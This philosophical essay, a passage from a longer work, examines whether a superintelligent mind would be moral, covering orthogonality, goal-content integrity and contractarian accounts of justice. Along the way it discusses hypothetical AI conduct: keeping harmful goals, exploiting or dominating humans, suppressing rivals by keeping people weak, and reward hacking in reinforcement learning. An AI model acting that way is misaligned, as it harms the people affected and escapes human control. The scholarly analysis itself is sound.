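*Internalists* think that moral judgement and motivation necessarily go together. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* describes a strong version, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something has a reason, or is motivated, to do it. *Conditional internalists* claim this only about people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. *Externalists* think that a moral judgement motivates someone only if she also has a suitable desire, such as a desire to do what is right. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45 per cent accepted or leaned towards externalism.

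Before eight o'clock, the mind knows that suffering counts and that it ought to relieve Ida's. If strong internalism is true, the mind must have some motivation to give her the dose, though many internalists allow that other motives can defeat this one. If conditional internalism is true, the mind must have this motivation if it meets the condition, but a mind so unlike ours may not meet it. If externalism is true, whether the mind is motivated to give her the dose depends on what it wants.

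None of these views settles whether the mind will give Ida the dose at nine. Internalists think that moral judgements bring motives with them, but they can accept that motives have other sources too. The mind will lose whatever motivation its old judgement gave it, but if it is also fond of Ida, it may give her the dose anyway.

Internalism alone doesn't show that a greater mind would behave well. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström lists three assumptions: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent who knows them is compelled to act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". About 65 per cent of the specialists in Dung's survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism. If their views on realism and internalism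 were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower.

Dung thinks that we would not be safe even if strong internalism were true. He considers *amoralists*, people who understand morality very well but are unmoved by it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and never feels inclined to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that they make genuine moral judgements, perhaps because they use "ought" in inverted commas, as R. M. Hare suggested. So a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and a strong internalist would conclude only that it had not made a sincere moral judgement.

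An internalist could answer that this machine doesn't really know the moral truth, so it isn't the kind of mind we were asking about. But if knowing the moral truth requires being motivated by it, we can't assume that a mind will know it just because it is intelligent.

### Caring about Ida and caring about what is right

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), distinguishes two things a good person might want. She might want Ida to be out of pain, her friends to do well and people to get what they deserve. Or she might want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. If the second is all she wants, she helps Ida only because helping is right.

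Smith used this distinction against externalists. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes too. For example, someone who loses an argument about basic political values will usually want to vote for a different party.
2. Internalists can explain this, because they think the new judgement itself brings the new motivation.
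3. Externalists have to explain it by a standing desire to do whatever is right.
4. Good people care directly about other people, honesty and justice. Caring only about doing what is right is a fetish, not a virtue.
5. So externalists give a false picture of good people.

The charge is easy to understand from Ida's point of view. If she thanked the mind and it replied that it had only been trying to do the right thing and she happened to be involved, she would probably feel a little hurt. At nine o'clock, this mind would have no motive left to help her.

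The best reply is that a good person can care about both and sometimes needs to. Hallvard Lillehammer argued in *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (1997) that wanting to do what is right as such can be admirable, particularly when someone's other concerns don't lead her to do it. Suppose the mind likes Ida but can't stand Otto, a rude patient in the next bed who is in just as much pain. If it helped only patients it cared about directly, Otto would get nothing. A desire to do what is right leads it to treat him too, and that doesn't look like a fetish. Nor is it a fetish for the mind to want to do the right thing, whichever that is, when it has one dose left and cannot tell which patient should have it. Externalists can add that a person who helps Otto because it is right may come to care about Otto himself.

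Smith's first premise also weakens his own side's case. If a good person's motivation reliably follows her moral judgement, it will do so even when that judgement changes for the worse. At eight o'clock, a mind with perfectly reliable motivation would lose its moral motive to help Ida, whether that motive came from a standing desire or from the judgement itself. Ida is safer with a mind whose concern for her does not depend on its moral opinions.

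### Intelligence in the service of any goal

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that we cannot expect a mind to have good goals just because it is intelligent. His *orthogonality thesis* is that, in principle, how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. An intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or its young because it had evolved, but an artificial mind could be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

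Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a mind could learn any moral truth and still not care. This would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He argues that the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. A mind might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming them, or it might be so alien that it had nothing like our beliefs and desires.

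He treats moral facts the same way. Perhaps anyone who fully understood them would be moved, but a mind could plan perfectly and still lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. Similarly, Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational and still very good at scheduling his operations.

These arguments show that intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, doesn't guarantee good conduct. But the mind in the hospital already knows the moral truth, so a lack of moral beliefs can't explain its indifference. If moral beliefs do motivate, it could ignore them only if it had some stronger desire or a very strange constitution.

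There is also a difference between what is possible and what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people treat the possible as likely, and so overestimate the chance that artificial minds will be hostile. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* draws a similar distinction and argues that some goals have an advantage in competition, because pursuing them makes a mind more intelligent, keeps its options open or improves its picture of the world. This would not help Ida much, because on that account, if minds tend towards any goal in the end, it is greater intelligence and not human morality.

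### Learning what one's goal is

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that Bostrom's own assumptions make an ethical superintelligence more likely than Bostrom allows. He starts with Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is unclear whether staples count, or paperclips that are too small to hold paper or so flimsy that they snap in use. Nobody could program answers to all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

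It is hard to see how a machine could correct its own goal. If it judges that goal by a further goal, then the further one was already its real goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". He answers that the standard can be coherence, which is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. The machine adjusts its beliefs and the possible versions of its goal until they fit together, much as people do when they work out what they really want.

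Petersen then argues that a coherent mind must cooperate with its future selves. He borrows Sharon Street's character Hortense, a version of Parfit's man. Hortense knows that she will change her mind when Tuesday comes, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to her operation. Petersen thinks she is more like two agents in conflict than one agent with odd tastes.

For software, the line between oneself and others is less clear. Engineers can copy or divide a program, so there may be no fact about which later program is the same machine. The machine would therefore see little difference between a future self that pursues its goals and a descendant that does. It would also see its designers as predecessors whose goals it had inherited, and would realise that they wanted paperclips that hold paper. Since the designers' goals are also continuous with other people's,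 it would end up trying to make everyone's goals cohere. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

If the mind in the hospital had learned its goals this way, it would probably give Ida her dose. She wants relief, and the people who love her want it for her. The news at eight o'clock doesn't change what any of them want, and the mind takes its values from their goals, not from separate facts about what matters.

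Two steps in the argument are doubtful, however. First, you can understand what your makers wanted from you without wanting it yourself. A woman may know that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm, and still become a dentist. Second, a blurred boundary can have clear cases on either side. It may be impossible to tell when a copied program becomes a different agent, but Ida is plainly not the hospital's future self.

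Petersen gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical. He admits that his argument may not apply to a machine with a goal simple enough to program in full, such as making paperclips to one exact specification.

### Could it revise a bad goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for an existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. People sometimes ask whether their goals are worth having. Dung reports Müller and Cannon as arguing that a mind that surpasses us in every other kind of thinking should also be able to reconsider its goals, and should recognise that making paperclips is not a worthwhile one. Dung adds Peter Railton's suggestion that learning about morality and learning about the rest of the world may depend on each other. Railton supports this with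 evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

In his summary of the debate, Dung also mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence that intelligence makes people moral, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had other reasons to oppose Hitler.

Dung accepts a good deal of this and still defends orthogonality:

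1. A superintelligence may be better than anyone at moral reasoning, and may know that its final goal is a bad one.
2. It may also be able to change that goal.
3. But it will do so only if it has a motive, and its motives come from the goals it has now.
4. Judged by those goals, changing them is usually a mistake, because it makes the mind less likely to achieve them.
5. So it will usually keep them.

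He compares this to playing for a football team. If I want my team to win, I have a reason not to become someone who wants the other side to win, since I might then join them. Bostrom makes the same point about *goal-content integrity*, but lists exceptions. A mind might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it, or might already want to become compassionate. The first exception is unlikely to apply to a dominant mind, which does not need anyone's trust.

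One objection is that people do revise their final goals. Dung replies that our most basic drives are more stable, and that people don't reason themselves out of wanting to breathe, for example. He also thinks artificial minds may differ from us. In *reinforcement learning*, developers train a system to maximise a score, and can make it very good at maximising almost any score they choose. Some systems have learned to go in circles in a video game because that collects more points than playing properly. Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary score could also produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence.

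A follower of Kant would reject the third step. If seeing that a goal is worthless can itself move a rational mind to drop it, the mind doesn't need a motive from its present goals to do so. Häggström notices a similar difficulty in his own defence of orthogonality. He assumes that minds can have stable final goals, but this would be in doubt if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true, so he admits that his argument "has a bit of circularity to it". Dung's account explains how a mind could know the truth and ignore it, but it doesn't show that the Kantian is wrong.

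If Dung is right, a paperclip maker can stay indifferent after learning a good moral truth. The same reasoning applies to minds with good goals. Suppose the hospital mind's final goal is that its patients should be free from pain. At eight o'clock, that goal gives it no reason to abandon the goal, because Ida would then suffer. So, on Dung's reasoning, a kind mind can stay kind after learning a terrible moral truth.

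If greater minds follow the moral truth, Ida may be worse off, because we have no guarantee that the true values would be good for us. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* describes superintelligences that people have designed to be friendly. As these superintelligences come to understand the universe better, they realise that human beings do not matter, and they reluctantly set us aside to pursue a higher purpose.

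*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that orthogonality treats knowledge and values as independent, whereas in living organisms they evolved together because both serve survival and growth. This is a good reason to doubt that evolved creatures could have just any goals, but a weaker reason to doubt it of minds that did not evolve. Even a mind driven to survive and grow need not care about Ida.

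*Against Coercion* (2026) makes the more ambitious claim that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. The paper bases this on a moral agent's duty to pursue the good. But an agent can fail to do its duty, and the paper itself points out that we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. We would still need internalism, or something like it, to predict what the AI will do.

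Both sides usually picture a mind with one settled goal. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* raises the possibility that a superintelligence would be unable to act because its possible goals conflict. The hospital mind, for example, might still be undecided at nine if it wanted both to relieve pain and to respond only to what counts.

### Should concern for Ida depend on such facts?

Melis Erdur, Matthew Bedke and Max Hayward think there is already something wrong with a mind that would base what it cares about on whatever it learned about the moral truth. They are criticising moral realists. Bedke and Hayward mainly target *non-naturalists*, who think that moral facts are of a special kind that science cannot discover and that cause nothing.

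In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* (2016), Erdur objects to the idea that cruelty is ultimately wrong because of how some independent moral reality happens to be. Bedke describes a dilemma that non-naturalists would face if they learned that the special moral properties they believe in do not exist. Giving up their moral beliefs would be immoral, but keeping them would seem irrational, because on their own view those beliefs were about the properties.

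In *Immoral realism*, Hayward (2019) starts by observing that we judge people by what would make them abandon a commitment. A man who would stop caring for his partner if she gained weight is a bad partner, even if her weight never changes. Similarly, it would be appalling to believe sincerely that nothing matters if the Mets lose tonight's baseball game. Hayward thinks Parfit's view that nothing would matter without non-natural facts is objectionable in the same way. These facts cause nothing, so Ida's pain would feel exactly the same without them.

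Hayward imagines an All Seeing Oracle who announces that there are no such facts. If the mind then withheld Ida's painkiller, Ida could fairly complain that the announcement had nothing to do with her. The case would be different if the mind learned that "Ida" was a dummy that felt nothing. Hayward accepts that we could give up our concern for others if they turned out to be imaginary.

Non-naturalists often say that moral facts exist necessarily, so the Oracle could never truthfully announce that there are none. Hayward replies that we can judge people's attitudes even to impossible situations. Someone who would be willing to torture a unicorn has a brutish character, even though unicorns could never exist. He adds that non-naturalists might rationally change their minds, so they need to decide what they would do then.

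David Enoch, who defends non-naturalism, accepts the conditional that if there are no non-natural properties, no action is wrong. But he denies that realists who lost their belief in these properties would have to conclude that no action is wrong. He compares the conditional to "If I have no brain, I have no thoughts". I have good reason to believe that, but if a scan showed that my skull was empty, I would conclude that thinking doesn't require a brain, not that I had no thoughts. Enoch calls such conditionals *junk knowledge*, a term he takes from Roy Sorensen. We can know that they are true, but we can't use them to reach their conclusions, because learning that the first part is true would destroy our reason for believing the whole.

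So if a realist mind believed the Oracle, it could give up its theory of why pain is bad and still give Ida her dose. This seems right, since most people are surer that pain is bad than of any theory in metaethics. But Enoch admits that he has no general account of when knowledge is junk, so Hayward could still deny that the moral conditional is like the one about brains.

Hayward had anticipated that realists might say they would change theories. He compares them to a utilitarian who says his theory would require him to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, but that he would abandon the theory if he ever reached the bridge. The comparison is not quite fair, because utilitarianism requires him to push, whereas the realist's conditional doesn't determine which of her beliefs she should give up. But Hayward also asks why anyone should believe in non-natural facts if pain could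 matter without them. A realist might answer that a physicist who abandoned her theory of gravity would still expect apples to fall, and that this is no reason to do without the theory now.

Enoch's reply doesn't cover the news at eight o'clock. The mind learned with certainty that suffering does not count, not that a theory about suffering was false, so it cannot save its old belief by rejecting a conditional. A human being who heard such an announcement should probably trust Ida's groans over it, and a realist can say that nobody will ever be justified in that kind of certainty. But if the mind is justified, the realist must accept that it no longer has a moral reason to relieve her pain. If the mind cares about Ida herself, it can still bring her the painkiller at nine. That wouldn't be wrong, because suffering that doesn't count gives it no reason to refuse either.

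## Does morality rest on a rough equality of power?

According to one old theory of justice, people follow rules against stealing, killing and breaking promises because each has something to fear and something to gain from the others. A dominant mind has neither reason to follow them. The theory therefore implies that the mind that runs Ida's hospital owes her nothing, since she cannot harm it and has nothing to offer it.

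Some defenders of the theory have meant that such a mind would have no motive to follow the rules, and others that it would do nothing wrong by breaking them.

### Gyges and Job

In *The Republic*, Plato gives the theory to Glaucon, who wants to hear Socrates refute it. Glaucon says it is best to wrong others and go unpunished, and worst to be wronged and unable to retaliate. Most people can't get the best and are afraid of the worst, so they agree not to wrong one another. Glaucon calls justice a compromise between the two, and says a man strong enough to refuse the agreement would be mad to accept it.

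Glaucon uses the story of the ring of Gyges to argue for this. A shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon claims that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would soon behave alike, because both could act "like a God among men". He adds that if someone had the ring and never used it to do wrong, other people would privately think him an idiot but praise him in public, for fear of suffering injustice themselves.

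Glaucon is guessing how people would behave. Even if he is right that people are just only when they have to be, the shepherd may still have had no right to kill the king.

Thomas Hobbes went further in *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of *Leviathan*. He argued that God's right to rule people, and to make them suffer, comes from "irresistible power" and not from having created them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

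1. By nature, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
2. People give up this right because none of them has the strength to enforce it, and they are safer without the struggle.
3. A being with irresistible power would have no reason to give it up.
4. So such a being keeps its right to rule everyone.

The argument rests only on God's power, and Hobbes says that if any man had ever had such power, he too could have ruled everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes finds support in the Book of Job, where Job's friends assume that Job must have sinned to deserve his suffering. God tells them they are wrong, but he justifies the suffering only by his power, asking Job where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes concludes that God may afflict the innocent.

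The first premise is the weak one. Hobbes uses "natural right" to mean a liberty, the absence of any obligation not to do something. A dominant mind can keep the liberty to torture villagers only if it had that liberty to begin with. If the villagers had a claim against torture before anyone made any agreements, the mind never had that liberty. Someone who believes in such claims will see the conclusion about Job as a reason to reject the premise.

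### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his second *Enquiry* (1751), gave the powerful less freedom than Hobbes did. He tried to show that justice depends on its usefulness by imagining conditions in which it would be useless. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother with property. If people cared about others as much as about themselves, they would not need promises. After a shipwreck, people may take whatever will save them, whoever owns it. Hume also imagined people who each live alone and need nobody else, and thought such a being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. The same would presumably be true of a lone mind.

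He then imagined rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they cannot resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. They would have no rights or property against us, and would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. Our compassion would be their only protection, and some philosophers would call that dependence a wrong in itself, however kind we were.

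Hume thought that gentle treatment was a duty. Sugden, an economist who works in Hume's tradition, argues in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (2021) that duties of humanity can be as strict as duties of justice. Hume thought that a father must look after his children and that a rich man must share some of what he does not need with people in want. In Hume's Britain, the law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants through local taxes. Sugden explains that duties of humanity and duties of justice differ in what causes the feelings behind them. We disapprove directly of a father who neglects his child, but we disapprove of someone who fails to repay a wealthy miser only because we value the general practice of repaying debts.

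This helps the weak only if the strong have the right feelings. In Hume's view, we are obliged to do something when neglecting it displeases us in a certain way. If a dominant mind felt no sympathy for the villagers, its cruelty would displease *us*, and Hume could call it vicious. But the mind need not care what displeases us. So its power would free it from the demands of justice, and without sympathy it might have no motive to be humane. Mark Murphy has since used accounts like Hume's to ask what reasons a perfect being would have.

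### Rawls and Gauthier

Rawls took most of his account of the *circumstances of justice* from Hume. These are the normal conditions under which people can cooperate and need to. People share a territory and have roughly similar powers, or at least nobody can dominate the rest. Everyone is vulnerable to attack, and others can block anyone's plans by joining forces. Resources are scarce, but not so scarce that cooperation breaks down, and people make conflicting claims on them. Rawls thought that without these circumstances there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage if nobody faced injury or death.

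A dominant mind and a village do not meet Rawls's full list of the circumstances of justice, because the mind can dominate the villagers. But Rawls also gives a short version, in which the circumstances hold whenever people make conflicting claims to the division of social advantages under moderate scarcity. A mind and a village that both want the same river seem to meet this condition. The comparison with courage does not exclude them either. Nobody needs courage in a world without danger, but the villagers need protection from the mind more than they need it from each other.

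Rawls did not think the strong may set the terms. He discusses an example from R. B. Braithwaite in which Matthew, who plays the trumpet, and Luke, who plays the piano, must divide up the evenings. Matthew prefers both playing at once to silence, and Luke prefers silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's method gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls replies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. In his own theory, people choose principles without knowing how strong or clever they are. He also wrote in 1963 that we owe justice to those who are capable of a sense of justice, which the villagers are. Lecture notes titled *Contractualism on animals* explain why a contract between rational agents seems to leave animals out, but that reason would not exclude Hume's weaker creatures, because they are rational.

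David Gauthier's theory stays much closer to Glaucon's. Gauthier is a *contractarian*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as someone who thinks moral norms get their force from mutual agreement. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tries to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral. If everyone simply pursues their own interest, they often all end up worse off than they could have been. Gauthier thinks it is therefore rational to become a *constrained maximiser*, someone who keeps to fair terms with others who will do the same. People can tell roughly who is like this, and they avoid dealing with anyone who is not.

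Gauthier also limits what people may do before they bargain. With some exceptions, they must not make others worse off than they would have been with no interaction. A gang that enslaves a village cannot count an offer to stop the beatings as a concession. Gauthier's reason for respecting this limit is that people who ignore it lose partners they need. A dominant mind does not need partners, so he gives it no reason to respect the limit.

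### The bargain in numbers

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows when a bargain with a stronger party breaks down. Suppose a powerful mind and a village deal with each other every year, and the mind cares only about its own payoff. It gets 3 a year while both sides cooperate. If it exploits the villagers, it gets 5 that year, and from then on they punish it as well as they can, perhaps by refusing to work or sabotaging its machines. Under this punishment, it gets P a year. The mind gives each year a fraction, δ, of the weight it gives the year before, because it is impatient or because the relationship might end.

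Exploiting the villagers gains the mind 2 now and costs it 3 − P in every later year. The weights of those years add up to δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which comes to δ/(1 − δ). So the mind does at least as well by cooperating if

(3 − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

When P is below 3, this simplifies to

δ ≥ 2/(5 − P)

| Payoff each year under the villagers' punishment (P) | Weight the mind must give the next year (δ) |
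|---|---|
| 0 | At least 0.4 |
| 1 | At least 0.5 |
| 2 | At least 0.67 |
| 2.5 | At least 0.8 |
| 3 or more | No weight below 1 is enough |

When P is 1, the mind will cooperate if it cares at least half as much about next year as about this year. As the villagers' punishment gets weaker, the mind must be more patient to cooperate. When P reaches 3, the mind does as well under punishment as it did under cooperation. It then gains 2 by defecting and loses nothing later, so patience makes no difference.

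If the mind relies on the villagers' work, they can lower P by going on strike, even if they cannot fight and the mind could easily kill them all. "Equality of power" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what holds the bargain together. A very strong mind may keep its bargains because it needs the villagers, while a much weaker one that does not need them may exploit them as soon as it can.

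The result also depends on how selfish the mind is. Suppose the villagers lose 12 a year when exploited, and the mind gives their losses a quarter of the weight of its own. Exploitation is then worth only 5 − 3 = 2 to it, less than the 3 it gets by cooperating, so it won't exploit them even if they can never punish it. *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) makes a similar point about artificial agents. It says that much work on machine ethics assumes humans will stay more powerful than the machines and so can give them incentives to cooperate. An agent that could impose its preferences by force would have to share humanity's goals as ends in themselves.

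### People with nothing to bargain with

Societies already include people who can neither contribute nor retaliate, such as infants, people with severe dementia and some people with severe disabilities. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people disabled from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Critics call their objection to this exclusion the *Vulnerability Objection*. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) describes it as a common criticism of theories that base justice on mutual advantage.

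Contractarian theories exclude infants and animals because self-interested bargainers seem to gain nothing by including them. Their inability to sign a contract is not the reason, since modern contractarians, as Eggers points out in *Applied ethics*, have a purely hypothetical agreement in mind.

Contractarians can answer part of this objection by treating morality as insurance. Anyone may have an accident or develop dementia, so able people have a selfish reason to want rules that protect people in those conditions. They also have a reason to protect most infants, who will grow up to contribute. But the bargainers know they were not severely disabled from birth and will never be sheep, so insurance gives them no reason to protect either group. A dominant mind that never expects to be weak has no use for the insurance.

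The philosopher Allen Buchanan contrasted two views of justice in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). If justice is reciprocity, only those who can contribute to cooperation have a claim to share in what it produces. If justice is *subject-centred*, a being's basic claims depend on its own characteristics, such as its needs and its capacities other than bargaining power. A hungry newborn then has a claim to food whether or not anyone will ever profit from feeding her, and the villagers' claims stay the same however powerful the mind becomes.

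Gauthier could ask why a self-interested agent should respond to someone else's needs. This is a reasonable question, and anyone who believes in subject-centred justice should try to answer it. But Gauthier's own account of why we should treat people well is also hard to accept. Suppose a man shoves a toddler off a swing because he wants to sit on it. If we explain what he did wrong by citing the benefits of being someone others will cooperate with, we leave out the toddler. The account also seems to protect the wrong things, because a machine that controlled the water supply but felt nothing would have plenty to bargain with and an abandoned child would have nothing.

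### Can mutual advantage protect the weak?

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) replies that a society based on mutual advantage need not exclude people who cannot contribute. He thinks critics have assumed a *Contribution Requirement*, under which only contributors can claim a share, and that a defender of mutual advantage can do without it.

His argument uses a game, which Sugden explains by adapting one of his own. Sugden's original game models a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. In each period, one worker falls ill and the others decide whether to pay into a collection for him. A worker who fails to pay when he should loses his good standing until he next makes a required payment, and in the meantime nobody has to help him if he falls ill. If the game is likely enough to continue, each worker does best by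 paying as long as the others do.

The society can also include a few people who fall ill as often as the others but can never pay, and always treat them as being in good standing. A worker who refuses to help them loses his own claim to help. If there are few enough of them, it is still in every able worker's interest to pay. Vanderschraaf thinks such a society might even protect embryos and some non-human creatures, so defenders of mutual advantage should worry more about including too many beings than too few.

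*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that such a theory *cannot* protect the vulnerable from the objection that it does not *guarantee* their protection. The game answers only the first objection, by showing that protection is possible. The second remains because the able workers could also have a stable arrangement that left the vulnerable out, and they would give up less under it.

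Sugden doubts that the wider arrangement is mutually advantageous, since no purely self-interested person would make a pact with someone who could never return the help. He suggests people include the vulnerable out of humanity, perhaps because it would be cruel to deny them such important insurance for something that isn't their fault. Once the rule exists, self-interest helps maintain it. He does not see why it matters whether we call it a rule of justice.

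Able workers help the vulnerable because they would otherwise lose the help of other able workers. A dominant mind doesn't need anyone's help, so it loses nothing if it loses its good standing. The game shows how the weak can be protected by several strong parties who need one another, but it doesn't show how the villagers could be safe from a single dominant mind.

### An equal it has not met

A mind that thinks it is supreme may be mistaken, though, or may not stay supreme for long. Hume says that humans plainly stand towards animals as they would towards his weaker creatures, and that Europeans' great superiority tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same position towards the native peoples of America. The Europeans then abandoned all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. Hume seems to think that they misjudged their position, but as Sugden notes, he does not explain why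 their actions were unjust as well as inhumane. Hume also says that men in many nations have reduced women to something like slavery, but that women commonly manage to break up the men's alliance.

A dominant mind could likewise be wrong to think that it has no equal, or that nothing stronger will ever replace it. Even a small doubt can give it a reason to cooperate if the possible punishment is severe enough. In the game, suppose the villagers cannot punish it, so P is 3. If it sees a 1 per cent chance that exploiting them will lead some stronger being to punish it, reducing its payoff by 100 a year, its expected payoff after exploiting them falls to 3 − 1 = 2 a year. It will then cooperate if it gives the next year a weight of at least 0.67.

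This assumes that a stronger being would be more likely to punish exploitation than to reward it. There is some reason to expect that, since the being could learn a lot about whether to trust the mind from how it had treated those who could not retaliate. But the being might also admire ruthlessness, or not care what happens to villages.

The protection would also weaken as the mind became more confident of escaping punishment. If the chance of punishment fell to 0.1 per cent, the mind's expected payoff would be 2.9, and the required weight would rise to about 0.95. Worse, a mind that feared a successor would have a reason to prevent one, perhaps by keeping the villagers weak and ignorant. The villagers might be safer, but the mind would be sparing them out of fear rather than for their sake, like a shepherd who suspects that his ring sometimes stops working.

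### Maria's violin

Suppose, then, that the mind is certain it has no equal and never will. It takes a violin that Maria, a villager, inherited from her grandfather, because it wants to study the wood. It leaves her a better violin and makes sure she is not upset for long.

If Hume is right, Maria cannot complain that the mind treated her unjustly. Her right to the violin came from rules that are useful between parties who need each other's restraint, and the mind does not need Maria's. Hume's rules of justice also cover promises, so it would not be unjust for the mind to break any promise it made her. Reasons of humanity would still apply. They would count heavily against torturing her, but they give her little to complain about here, because the mind has treated her gently.

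The mind also still has reasons to promote what is good, because Maria's pain is just as bad however strong the mind is. Ideals of character still apply too, since an invincible mind that bullied her would still be a bully. The dispute is about whether the mind owes duties to Maria herself. The argument rules these duties out only if they all come from a bargain, or from rules that need one.

Most people will probably think that the mind has wronged Maria by taking her violin. A follower of Hume can explain this as a habit. We learned the rules of property among people of roughly equal power, and we go on applying them where they are no longer useful. That may be true, but we also think it wrong to steal from a completely paralysed man who has no friends or relatives. Few people would change their minds about him after hearing how they came to think this.

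Hume's view is most plausible when applied to property. If the mind and the villagers have never shared any rules about who owns what, it may be unclear whether the violin is Maria's as far as the mind is concerned. But we don't need a rule about ownership to see why Maria could object if the mind broke her fingers.

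## Would a supreme mind have our reasons to help others?

Suppose the dominant mind leaves Maria's fingers alone, but one day a roof beam falls towards her hand. The mind could catch the beam with no effort but lets it fall. When someone asks why, it says it had no particular reason. Most people would think the mind had done wrong, or at least that it lacked something.

Mark Murphy, a philosopher at Georgetown University, argues in *God's Own Ethics* (2017) that God could do the same and still be perfect. By "God" he means an absolutely perfect being, an idea he takes from the medieval theologian Anselm. He is trying to solve the problem of evil, or why such a being would allow so much suffering. Murphy thinks God doesn't need a reason to allow it, whereas theists usually answer that suffering serves some greater good or that we can't expect to understand God's reasons.

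Richard Swinburne, who thinks a perfect being would bring about others to love, disagrees. Murphy (2022), in *God is Not Best-Acting*, restates Swinburne's argument roughly as follows:

1. A being that knows everything knows what it morally ought to do.
2. Knowing this gives it some motivation to do it.
3. If it is also all-powerful, no obstacle or contrary urge will stop it.
4. So it always does what it morally ought to do.

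Murphy objects to the first step's assumption that there is something God morally ought to do. If there isn't, even an all-knowing being has no such truth to know. We used Ida's painkiller to ask whether a mind that knew the moral truth would care about it, whereas Murphy asks whether the moral truths that apply to us apply to God at all. He assumes that someone morally ought to do something only if they have decisive reasons to do it, so his answer depends on what reasons God has.

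### Toes and eels

Murphy relies on a distinction from Joshua Gert's *Brute Rationality* (2004). If you have a *requiring reason* to do something, it is irrational not to do it unless something weighs against that reason. Suppose you want a cup of coffee from the other side of the room and can take any of several equally easy routes, one of which would mean stepping on somebody's toes. You have a requiring reason to go another way, and having no preference between the routes wouldn't excuse stepping on the toes.

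A *justifying reason* makes an act rational to choose without making it irrational to decline. Suppose an interesting documentary about eels is on television. If someone asks why you are watching it, "It's interesting" is a good answer. But if you sit in the kitchen instead, you don't need an excuse, even if you have nothing else to do.

In Murphy's view, the good of creatures gives God justifying reasons to promote it, but not requiring ones. God could catch the beam for Maria's sake or let it fall, and either choice would be rational.

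In his review of *God's Own Ethics*, Duncan (2018) complains that Murphy spends only a paragraph on this distinction and gives no everyday examples. The distinction also conflicts with a more common view, on which reasons differ in strength and rationality requires us to do whatever the strongest ones favour. On that view, it is slightly irrational to sit in the kitchen if watching the eels would be better. Few people would say so, which gives Gert some support. But we might also excuse the evening in the kitchen because it is good in its own way and we can't rank it against watching the eels. That explanation wouldn't help Murphy, because there is nothing good about a beam landing on Maria's hand.

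A documentary is also a trivial matter. Duncan imagines finding a machine with a button that only he can press, which would rid the world of malaria with no harmful side effects. He leaves it alone, explaining that he doesn't wish to concern himself with malaria, even for the moment it would take. This would be very strange, which suggests that other people's suffering gives us requiring reasons. In *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*, Murphy agrees that every human being should care about every other's suffering. He therefore has to explain why it would be different if God were standing in front of the button.

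### Four explanations that may not reach God

A broken hand is bad for Maria, but that alone doesn't show that anyone else has a reason to prevent it. Murphy points out that a reason relates a fact, an action and an agent. The fact that a soup contains peanuts may be a reason for Ben, who is allergic, to leave it, but not for Anna, who isn't. Murphy also thinks that the more two agents differ, the more we should expect their reasons to differ, and God differs from us more than anything else does.

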